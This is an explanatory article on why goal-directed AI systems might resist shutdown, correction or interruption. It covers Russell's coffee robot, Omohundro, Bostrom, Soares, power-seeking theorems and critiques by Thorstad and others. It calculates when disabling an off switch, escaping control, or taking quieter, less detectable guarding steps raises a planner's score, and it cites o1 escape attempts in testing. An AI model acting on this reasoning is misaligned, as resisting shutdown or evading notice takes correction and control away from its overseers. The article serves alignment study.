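# Preventing human interruption as an instrumental step in plans for ordinary tasks

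## Why would a machine told to fetch coffee guard its off switch?

A machine that works towards a goal can have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even when the goal is harmless and nobody built the machine to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he wrote of a robot on an errand that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His line answers people who regard the off switch as an obvious safeguard, because a capable machine would have a reason to make sure that nobody could use it. Alan Turing had imagined this safeguard in a 1951 radio lecture, suggesting that people might keep thinking machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments".

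The reasoning is about plans, and the robot makes it easy to picture. A plan is a set of steps meant to bring about a stated result, some of which may depend on what happens. For example, a plan for getting coffee could be to walk to the café and, if the queue is long, use the machine on the second floor. The planner is the system that searches for a plan and selects one, and its scoring rule is the quantity it uses to rank the candidates. The executor is whoever carries out the plan. Russell's robot is both planner and executor. The argument takes a different form for a navigation app, which only plans while a person drives.

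### The argument in steps

Suppose an office robot's only task is to bring its owner a cup of coffee, and its score is the probability that the coffee arrives.

1. The robot can bring the coffee only while it is running.
2. Somebody might switch it off before the coffee arrives.
3. If the robot disables its off switch beforehand, a shutdown becomes less likely and the coffee becomes more likely.
4. The planner selects whichever plan makes the coffee most likely.
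5. So the plan it selects includes disabling the switch.

Disabling the switch is a guarding step, meaning a step that a plan includes because it makes human interruption less likely or less effective. It is also an instrumental step, included because it helps to reach the goal and not because it is wanted for itself. Walking to the café is instrumental in the same way. Under this scoring rule, the two steps differ only in how much each adds to the chance of getting coffee.

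The list assumes that the machine is, in Russell's words, "sufficiently intelligent" to understand that a shutdown would end the errand. It also assumes that the machine can consider actions that affect the switch, and that the benefit of disabling it outweighs the drawbacks. The size of that benefit depends on how likely a shutdown was in the first place.

Most real tasks have a range of better and worse outcomes, not just success and failure. The usual scoring rule for these tasks is expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Say that hot coffee is worth 10, cold coffee 4 and no coffee 0. A plan with a 70% chance of hot coffee, a 20% chance of cold and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of 7 + 0.8 + 0, or 7.8. If success is worth 1 and everything else 0, expected utility equals the probability of success, so the coffee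 robot above is a special case.

Russell also presented the argument as a toy problem in an online exchange with other AI researchers, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The problem is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. Here the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A simulated human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and it is hard to dispute if pressing the button does not hinder the errand, as the toy problem seems to assume.

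### A reason without an instinct

A machine needs no survival instinct to guard its off switch, and none of the five steps mentions one. Even so, a common objection is that the argument reads a human fear into a machine. Russell's book quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook, as saying that AIs have "no reason" to have self-preservation instincts unless people build them in. LeCun may well be right about instincts, but the errand itself gives the robot a reason to guard the switch. Russell points out that the robot would still have this reason if its designer left out the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which orders a robot to protect its own existence. For a machine, he writes, "death isn't bad per se". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which models the problem as a game between a human and a robot, likewise argues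 that even a robot completely indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal.

A robot that feared shutdown would still fear it after delivering the coffee, but on Russell's argument, a robot's instrumental reason to avoid shutdown ends with the delivery unless it has something further to do or protect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that software agents can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so preserving one particular body may matter little to them. A robot also has less reason to guard its off switch if a second robot is ready to take over the errand. Some goals reverse the reasoning, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) mentions in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

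### From the chess robot to the coffee robot

Omohundro (2008) had made the argument eight years earlier about a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot, warning that "without special precautions, it will resist being turned off". His reasoning started from the definition of an intelligent system in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whatever its internal design. He then argued that sufficiently powerful systems would come to behave as maximisers of expected utility, since a system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. For a chess robot with consistent preferences, any action that lets people turn it off has very low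 utility, because once off it plays no more games.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) takes the same example further. When nervous onlookers ask about safety, the roboticist tells them, "We can always unplug it!" But the robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so maximising expected utility gives it a subgoal of preventing that. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the subgoal becomes stopping the roboticist permanently, because the robot's utility function counts only games won and nothing in it "gives a negative weight to murder".

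Bostrom generalized the idea in his *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal in most circumstances, and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often act on it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing. Bostrom hedged this more than Omohundro had, writing that agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would care about it "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He also disliked Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He gave the example of tax returns, which nearly everyone has instrumental reasons to fill out but no drive to.

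The coffee example comes from Russell. His 2016 *Scientific American* essay, "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?", describes a robot with "the sole directive of fetching coffee" that would have "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Such a machine's wish to go on existing, he wrote, is "not innate". The famous line does not appear in that essay, though a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues cites it as the source. By 2019 Russell had strengthened his wording, saying that disabling the off switch arises "as a necessary subgoal" of fetching coffee, curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

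Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible, which has no end, so a shutdown always interferes with it. Russell's robot only has to fetch one coffee, which takes ten minutes, and on most mornings nobody would think of stopping it. This makes Russell's example the harder case, because there is more room to doubt that guarding the switch is worth the effort. If the argument works there, it should work for a great many ordinary tasks.

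### Shutdown, correction and interference

Interruption here means any human act that stops or redirects a machine's plan. Switching the machine off is one such act, and a person could interrupt the coffee errand in at least three ways.

Shutdown means switching off the machine that is carrying out the plan. For example, an owner in a meeting might hear the robot clattering down the stairs and reach for its off button. The robot could guard against shutdown by disabling the button or, less drastically, by setting out while the owner is distracted by a phone call.

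Correcting a machine means changing its goal or instructions. Suppose a robot is halfway to the café when its owner calls to say that tea would be better. Nobody is switching the robot off, so the argument that it can't fetch coffee if it's dead doesn't apply. But if its plans are scored only on coffee, the tea plan scores zero, and ignoring the call would be a way to guard against correction. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that resists any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom called the aim of keeping one's final goals unchanged "goal-content integrity". He thought it in a sense more fundamental than survival, because an agent that survives a change of goal no longer works for the old one. He limited the point to final goals, since an intelligent agent revises its subgoals all the time. A robot whose final goal was to bring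 whatever its owner currently wants would therefore lose nothing by switching to tea. Researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or switch it off.

Interference means obstructing the work without acting on the machine or its instructions, as when a stranger steps in front of the robot and buys the last cup. In Russell's lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, the robot reasons that it must disable its off switch to get the coffee, then adds that it must "Taser all other Starbucks customers". The line is a joke, but the customers do lower the probability of coffee, even though they have nothing against the robot and may not know that it has a task. An executor without an off switch can still have reason to guard against interference, so this is the part of the argument that applies most directly to plans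 that people carry out.

### Three claims that need different support

Omohundro's 2008 paper has it that the chess robot *will* resist. His one-sentence version from 2016 is that a system with the goal of playing chess *should* try to keep itself running. Russell wrote in 2016 of an incentive. These are not the same assertion, and discussions of the subject often run three claims together:

- A guarding step would help the plan succeed.
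- The highest-scoring plan contains a guarding step.
- A real system would act on such a plan.

The philosopher David Thorstad observes in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's thesis "contains an inference between two claims". The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, and the second is that agents are likely to pursue those things. Whether the second claim follows from the first is a large question of its own.

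Whether a step that guards against interruption helps to complete an errand depends only on how likely an interruption is and how well the step prevents it. This applies to people as well as AI. A courier who turns off his phone so that the office cannot cancel a delivery makes the delivery more likely, whether or not he should have turned it off.

To show that the highest-scoring plan includes guarding the off switch, one has to compare it with every other available plan. A robot might deliver the coffee before anyone thinks of stopping it, in which case guarding the switch might only have made it late. The result also depends on which plans the planner can consider. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a Utrecht University research project, objects to Omohundro that a chess program searches only over chess moves, so no amount of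 computing power would let it find a strategy involving the power cable. This is correct about chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes plugs and roboticists, and the post itself raises the possibility of algorithms with a wider search space. *Fetch the coffee*, a forum reply to the debate with LeCun, makes a similar distinction. It dismisses serious concern about a machine with a hard-coded coffee routine, even if the machine occasionally spills coffee on someone. Its concern is an agent that has only general abilities, such as a grasp of everyday physics and language, and works out for itself how to get the coffee. If such a planner's scoring rule and possible plans are specified, a proof or a calculation can settle whether its best plan includes guarding the switch.

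No proof of that kind can settle what a real system does, because the system may not search through plans and score them, or it may search badly and miss the guarding step. Bostrom argued that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. This gives some ground for expecting the step to appear as systems improve, but the evidence that matters here is observation. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) took early tests of OpenAI's language model o1 as a sign that the predicted behaviour had begun to appear. She also reported that the escape attempts came in a small percentage of cases, after the testers had strongly prompted the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Even a clear observation doesn't establish the cause, because shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown for whatever reason. A language model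 might show it by echoing stories about rebellious machines, or by misreading an instruction, without having compared any plans.

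## When does guarding against interruption improve a plan?

A guarding step improves a plan when the interruptions it prevents would have cost the plan more than the step itself does. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the comparison needs four numbers:

- s is the chance that the plan succeeds if nobody interrupts it.
- p is the chance that somebody interrupts it before the task is complete.
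- q is the chance of interruption that remains after the guarding step.
- c is the amount by which the step lowers the chance of success, for example by using up time or battery.

Assume for now that every interruption ends in failure, and that people are as likely to interrupt a plan that is going well as one that is going badly. The plain plan then succeeds with probability s(1 − p) and the guarded plan with probability (s − c)(1 − q), so guarding pays when

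(s − c)(1 − q) > s(1 − p).

In an illustrative case, the coffee robot brings the coffee 99% of the time if nobody stops it. Somebody stops it on the way 2% of the time, and disabling the off switch reduces that to 0.1%. Without disabling the switch, the plan's chance of success is 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.970. If disabling the switch also lowers the robot's success rate when nobody stops it from 99% to 98.9%, the guarded plan's chance of success is 0.989 × 0.999, or 0.988. A planner that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore select the guarded plan.

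Guarding no longer improves the plan once c exceeds about 0.019. In general, the limit on c is s(p − q)/(1 − q), which is close to the chance of interruption that the step removes. If people interrupt only one errand in ten thousand, the limit is about 0.0001, and almost any delay to the coffee would push c above it. But if c is zero, guarding improves the plan whenever q is smaller than p, however rare interruptions are.

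Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the condition more generally. They compare two choices from the same starting point, with the same rule for whatever comes afterwards. If only success counts, the better choice is the one more likely to succeed according to the planner's model of the world. That model may be wrong, so a robot might disable a switch that nobody was going to press. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against using past successes to judge whether disabling the switch helps. Errands on which nobody touches the switch may go well more often because owners leave a robot alone when it is doing well, and disabling the switch would not itself make the robot perform better.

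### The risk that somebody notices

A guarding step can itself cause an interruption. An owner who finds the off button taped over may well carry the robot back to its cupboard. Suppose there is a 3% chance that someone notices the guarding step and therefore stops the plan. The guarded plan's score drops to 0.988 × 0.97, or 0.958, which is below the plain plan's 0.970. With these numbers, guarding improves the plan only if that chance is below about 1.8%.

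The limit is so low because the robot was unlikely to be interrupted in the first place. Even a step that takes no time or effort and prevents every other interruption makes the plan worse if its chance of arousing suspicion and provoking an interruption is higher than p.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a formula that includes this risk. The net gain from a guarding step is the chance that it works times the expected loss it removes, minus the loss from making the attempt, minus the chance that it provokes people times the extra loss when it does. Accepting human oversight has a net gain of zero. For the coffee robot with a 3% chance of discovery, the formula yields a net loss of about 0.012, which matches the gap between 0.970 and 0.958. Clark stresses that exposure to interruption gives a machine a reason to want less exposure, but guarding improves its plan only if an available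 step has a positive net gain.

Clark also observes that employees and firms face the same calculation about their bosses and regulators. Employees and firms almost never try to get rid of these overseers, but they do lobby them and make themselves hard to replace. This suggests that the risk of discovery often leads to quieter guarding steps rather than to the plain plan. For example, the robot could set out while its owner is on the phone. If that halves the chance of interruption to 1%, carries a penalty of 0.001 and arouses no suspicion, the plan scores 0.979. This is higher than the scores for the plain plan and for disabling the switch at a 3% risk of discovery.

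All these calculations treat the chance of interruption as fixed. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes that formal models of shutdown commonly do the same, although the chance may depend on how the machine behaves. People may shut down an agent because they suspect that it has reason to seize control, and an agent that expects this has more reason to avoid shutdown. The same dependence can also favour the plain plan, because a robot that has left its switch alone for a year may face a lower chance of interruption than one with a history of tampering.

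### Short jobs and long ones

The longer a task takes, the more time people have to interrupt it. If the chance of interruption is 0.1% per minute, a ten-minute errand has about a 1% chance of being interrupted, and a ten-hour job has about a 45% chance. Guarding against interruption therefore improves a plan less when the task is short.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the opposite extreme, a job that never ends. A machine receives one unit of reward per time step while it is running, and at each step there is a fixed chance that people shut it down permanently. The machine can give up some reward once to escape human control and end that risk. It also discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before.

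With that discount factor and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the machine's expected total is 50.25 units if it leaves people in control and 99 if it escapes. Escaping is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 48.75 units. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, the penalty would have to be below about 3.74 units. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, escaping isn't worthwhile even without a penalty, because the machine gets nothing during the step it spends escaping.

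These figures depend heavily on the assumptions that the rewards continue forever and that the escape always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the machine with the limit of 48.75 would need at least a 51% chance of success to justify even an attempt that sacrificed no reward. That is still a much bigger gamble than the coffee robot could justify, because the machine with the endless job stands to lose about half of its future rewards anyway, whereas the robot stands to lose 2% of one coffee.

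Designers can unintentionally lengthen a machine's time horizon. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes an architecture for long-lived personal assistants that motivates good work with the prospect of a continuing relationship with the user. The paper acknowledges that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from termination. Its proposed safeguards, which a robot with no stake beyond fetching one coffee would not need, include giving the agent little authority at first and making it easy for the user to reset the relationship.

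### Interruptions that cost little or help

Many interruptions do not end in failure. Let r be the chance that the task still gets done after an interruption. Guarding then pays when

(s − r)(p − q) > c(1 − q).

The left side is the damage an interruption does, multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If r is 0, this is the same inequality as before. If r equals s, an interruption does no damage, so there is no reason to prevent it.

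The damage an interruption does can vary widely within one task. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studied drones whose supervisors temporarily take over the steering. One continuous takeover of 20 steps led to a lost-success rate of 48%, compared with about 30% for four separate takeovers of five steps each. Takeovers by an antagonistic supervisor did the most harm, and those by an ideal planner did the least. Preventing a long, hostile takeover would therefore help a drone much more than preventing a brief, competent one.

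With a second robot standing by that has a 98% chance of bringing the coffee, the largest loss that guarding can cause while still improving the plan falls from about 0.019 to about 0.0002. Clark excludes such tasks from his argument, along with tasks that finish by themselves once the machine has started them. But a replacement helps only if people wanted to stop the first robot and still want the errand done. An owner who no longer wants coffee will stop both robots. And if the planner arranges the replacement itself, for instance by running a copy of its own program on another machine, it is already guarding against interruption.

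Only interruptions that come before the task is complete count towards p, so an owner who switches the robot off every evening does not raise p for the task of making the morning coffee.

People's corrections can also raise the chance of success, in which case guarding against them harms the plan. This is probably common, because people tend to step in when something is going wrong. Suppose that on 2% of errands the robot heads for a café that has closed. It would then find coffee elsewhere 10% of the time on its own, but 90% of the time if its owner called to redirect it. A step that blocked 19 out of 20 such calls would lower the robot's overall chance of success by about 1.5 percentage points, even if the step had no other downside.

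Clark accepts this limit on his argument. A machine that is certain of its goal can still benefit from oversight if people catch mistakes it would otherwise make. This reason for oversight is separate from the possibility that an interruption is evidence about what people want. Clark points out that it weakens as the machine becomes more competent and makes fewer mistakes.

A scoring rule can make responding to corrections part of the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents on requests that the user revises halfway through, and counts a run as a success only if it satisfies the final version. An agent that ignored the revision would usually fail. But the rule gives an agent no reason to accept being switched off, since a run that ends early also fails. It could even favour finishing before the user can make the request harder.

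In the inequality, a person's decision counts the same as any other obstacle. A jammed door and an owner's order to stop both lower the chance of getting coffee, so the planner has the same reason to get around either one. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, regards this as a basic design problem. An agent that gives up at every setback is useless for long projects, but extreme persistence becomes resistance to correction.

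### The broom and the cauldron

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a modest goal is not enough to prevent trouble. He used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods, and Mickey cannot stop it.

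In MIRI's transcript of the talk, Mickey is a programmer who gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. His program predicts the average score for each available action and outputs an action whose predicted average is relatively high.

Soares finds two faults in this program. The first is that the score leaves out most of what matters to Mickey, who might score a flooded workshop at −10 and somebody's death at −1,000,000. Soares quotes Russell's remark that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values. The broom's obedience to its owner is one of the variables the score leaves out.

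The second fault matters for modest goals. The broom's goal looks as limited as a goal can be, since it earns nothing for extra buckets and no outcome scores more than 1. But the program ranks actions by their expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability can always go a little higher. Even at 99.9%, a broom with resources to spare fetches another pail, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

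Guarding works the same way. Suppose that a tenth of the remaining 0.1% is the chance that Mickey stops the broom. Preventing this would add at most 0.0001 to the score. A person would ignore so small a gain, but the program counts any gain, however small. It will add the guarding step if the step's other effects lower the score by less than 0.0001, and for a broom with nothing else to do, that reduction may be close to zero. Soares draws the same conclusion about shutdown, and shows that rewriting the score to mention a suspend button creates new difficulties.

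The gain from guarding is so small that a slight risk can outweigh it. If the guarding step had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of alarming Mickey into stopping the broom, it would lower the score. The example therefore shows that a maximiser with a modest goal has a reason to take any guarding step that takes little enough effort and is unlikely enough to be noticed, however little the step achieves. It does not show that the maximiser will resist interruption even when resisting lowers its score.

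Maximising also makes it harder to say when the task is complete. The broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so it can always gain a little by staying active to check. If its score depends on the cauldron still being full an hour later, shutting it down after the last bucket could also lower that score. The exemption for interruptions after completion may then rarely apply. Soares adds that a system with a limited overall goal may have subprocesses with open-ended goals, such as making the best possible use of memory.

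### Asking for less than the maximum

Soares says that people intuitively want the broom to "not try too hard". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a kind of AI that follows orders of limited scope. It calls these orders "satisficing", meaning that a bounded amount of effort and resources is enough to carry them out. According to the entry, this helps only if the AI's preference for a completed task does not keep rising as more effort goes into it. Mickey's broom meets this requirement for buckets of water but not for the probability of success.

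A satisficing planner accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. If the threshold for the coffee robot is 0.95, the plain plan qualifies at 0.970 and the planner need not look for a better one. But the guarded plan also qualifies at 0.988, as does the guarded plan with a 3% risk of discovery at 0.958, which a maximiser would reject in favour of the plain plan. Satisficing therefore permits the plain plan without excluding the guarded ones, and the choice may then depend on which acceptable plan the search finds first. A search that starts with the simplest plans would probably choose the plain plan, but a planner that picks the highest-scoring acceptable plan is still maximising.

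If the threshold is set at 0.98, the plain plan fails and the guarded plan passes, so an owner who demands coffee that reliably is in effect asking for the guarding step. The threshold must also apply to the probability of success rather than to the outcome. "A cauldron that is at least 90% full" is a less demanding outcome than a full one, but a planner that maximises the probability of reaching it will behave much as the broom does.

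Another approach is to subtract a penalty for effort. In the first example, disabling the switch raises the score by about 0.018, so a larger penalty would make the plain plan score higher. This amounts to raising c, and it does little when a guarding step takes almost no effort. Some guarding steps even save effort. Suppose the robot has to repeat its ten-minute trip after an interruption. Lowering the chance of interruption from 2% to 0.1% saves an average of about 11 seconds, so if disabling the switch takes five seconds, a penalty on time favours disabling it.

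Designers could also penalise side effects, which Arbital calls the problem of low impact. Disabling an off switch is a side effect, so a well-designed penalty might prevent it. A comment on the Arbital page warns that a naive version ends with "the whole universe maximized to minimize 'impact'". The planner would still be maximising just as hard, but for a different objective.

Quantilisation limits maximising by choosing at random among the better plans from a trusted source. For example, the source could be a large collection of plans that people have made for fetching coffee. The planner ranks them by score and draws one at random from the top tenth, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the collection. If one human plan in 10,000 involves disabling an off switch, the chance of drawing such a plan is at most one in 1,000, whereas a maximiser would pick it every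 time if it scored highest. The average score is somewhat lower than a maximiser's, and over thousands of errands the planner may still pick a rare plan. The protection also works only if guarding steps are rare in the source. If one courier in ten switches off his phone to avoid cancellations, and those couriers' plans score best, then every plan in the top tenth includes switching off the phone.

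## Does it follow that most goals lead to resisting shutdown?

The coffee robot has had only one goal so far, so any step that made the coffee more likely raised its score. An agent with several goals may decide differently. Thorstad (2026) uses this point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* to argue that even if staying in operation serves a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that agents will probably avoid shutdown. An agent that wants to fetch coffee may also want to respect people's wishes, and disabling its off switch would then help with the first goal but harm the second. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing what else it wants and how it weighs conflicting goals.

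Thorstad (2026) gives a human example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

On a short errand, even a weak second goal can change the decision. In the earlier example, disabling the switch raised the chance of coffee by only 0.018. If coffee is worth 1 to the robot and leaving its owner in control is worth 0.02, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. The machine with the endless job stood to gain almost 49 units by escaping, so it would take a much stronger second goal to change its decision.

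A second goal weakens the incentive to resist shutdown only if it conflicts with resisting. A robot whose goals are to fetch coffee, deliver the post and water the plants has three reasons to stay on, so adding goals can strengthen the incentive.

Thorstad argues against the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Restricting the claim to catastrophes helps his case, because a catastrophe would ruin so many goals that most agents would have a reason to stop. But hardly any goal suffers if an office robot leaves unnoticed while its owner is on the phone. On an ordinary errand, having several goals gives a machine a reason to accept shutdown only if it gives some weight to people's control over it.

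Thorstad expects language models to have learned such competing aims. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. Its answer shows that it can recognise a competing aim that its instructions left out. The answer is weaker evidence of what the model would do in the middle of a task, and infecting everyone is much more obviously wrong than taping over a button.

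### Which goals, and what counts as serving them?

Whether most goals favour survival depends on how one counts goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent called Sia, whose desires are random, and uses standard decision theory to work out which choices she is likely to make. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more options later. But as Clark reports, Gallow concludes that Sia is no more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival.

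Two of these biases can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that an early choice that opens up more options belongs to more of Sia's possible contingency plans, which makes her somewhat more likely to make it, but it also leaves more to chance, which makes her somewhat less likely to. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

Clark replies that his argument doesn't depend on how desires are distributed. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever other agents might want. This is compatible with Gallow's result, which concerns agents whose goals nobody knows, whereas the owner who sends a robot for coffee knows at least what task it has.

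*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes a middle position. It finds some truth in the claim that agents with different goals will tend to pursue power, but argues that it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which an office robot doesn't have.

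Bostrom's argument rests on claims about what promotes an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for a step to "promote" a goal. On one kind of account, a step promotes a goal by making it more likely, and on another, by fitting it well. Sharadin argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of instrumental convergence. This is a problem for predictions about arbitrary intelligent agents, but less so for the coffee robot, because its designer has already decided what counts as promoting its goal by scoring plans on the probability of coffee.

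In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler object to a different part of Bostrom's thesis, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Suppose the robot gives up its coffee goal when its owner asks for tea. By the time it is worse at getting coffee, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Southan and his co-authors conclude that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

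If they are right, a machine can accept correction without being irrational. But a planner might still resist correction, because it compares plans by its current scoring rule. The objection also doesn't apply to shutdown, because switching a robot off stops its work without changing its goal.

### Counting reward functions

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, the kind of model used in Russell's toy problem. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed and asked what the optimal policy does under different reward functions.

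In a small example of their result, a robot must either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms.

```
              +-- Off (permanent)
Fork ---------+
              +-- On ---+-- Kitchen
                        +-- Office
                        +-- Corridor
```

Suppose the robot maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. It will go to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. In six of them, "Off" has the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on.

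The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, exchanging the rewards of "Off" and "Kitchen" produces one that makes staying on optimal. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on, and extra rooms add more counterparts. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game *Pac-Man*, where a ghost can end the game at once but staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death. This result comes from the layout of the states, so it holds even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

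The counting gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others, and that they usually try to choose good reward functions. The proof also covers only optimal policies in finite models, and real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and shows that the tendency extends to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices towards different outcomes.

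The shutdown result also depends on a long horizon. If the robot considers only the reward at its next step, it compares the rewards for "Off" and "On" and ignores the rooms. For this robot, the two choices are equally likely to be optimal when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Somebody chose the reward function for an ordinary errand, so the share of all possible reward functions that favour staying on is weak evidence about it. Suppose the robot earns its only reward by handing over the coffee. If it reaches the fork after the delivery, all four final states are worth nothing, and shutting down is as good as any other choice. If it reaches the fork with the coffee still in its hand, it does better by staying on, but we can work that out from the errand without counting reward functions. The fork also leaves out how likely an interruption is and how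 much time it takes to guard against one.

### Goals that fit the training

An AI system gets its goals from training, which makes some goals much more likely than others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that fit an agent's training. A goal fits if everything the agent learned to do in training was the best way to achieve it.

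Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game *CoinRun*, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so changing their rewards doesn't affect how well a goal fits the agent's training. They take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a recurrent state, which is one the agent can keep returning to or stay in.

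Suppose the robot can go to an unfamiliar kitchen on its next step and remain there. With a discount factor of two-thirds, the reward for being in the kitchen counts 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3 times, while the reward for shutdown counts only once.

| | Reward for shutdown | Reward per step in the kitchen | Total from shutting down | Total from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
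| After the swap | 2 | 10 | 2 | 30 |

Under the original goal, the robot gets a reward of 10 from shutdown and a total of 6 from the kitchen. After the swap, it gets 2 from shutdown and 30 from the kitchen. If shutdown was the better option at first, the swap always makes the kitchen better, provided the robot collects the kitchen reward more than once. This is because shutdown can be better at first only if its reward is larger than the reward for one kitchen visit, and the swap moves that larger reward to the kitchen, where the robot can collect it repeatedly.

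The farther away a recurrent state is, the less the agent can discount the future. For a room the robot can reach in two steps and then stay in, the discount factor must be above 0.5. For a room ten steps away, it must be above about 0.82. If n recurrent states meet the condition, at least n goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown for each goal that leads it to choose shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

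Krakovna and Kramar turn that share into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits. Thorstad finds this implausible. He imagines someone finding an unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, and learning that they could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children would not make them much less likely to walk away. They have never been in this situation, but they have learned that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a system could learn from familiar cases that it should honour a request to shut down.

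Krakovna and Kramar present the equal chances as a simplifying assumption and say they would like future work to relax it. Their conclusion can also hold if the chances are somewhat unequal. With nine recurrent states, a goal that favours shutdown would have to be more than nine times as likely as each rival goal for shutdown to become the more likely choice. Training might well make it that likely, but someone would have to show that it does.

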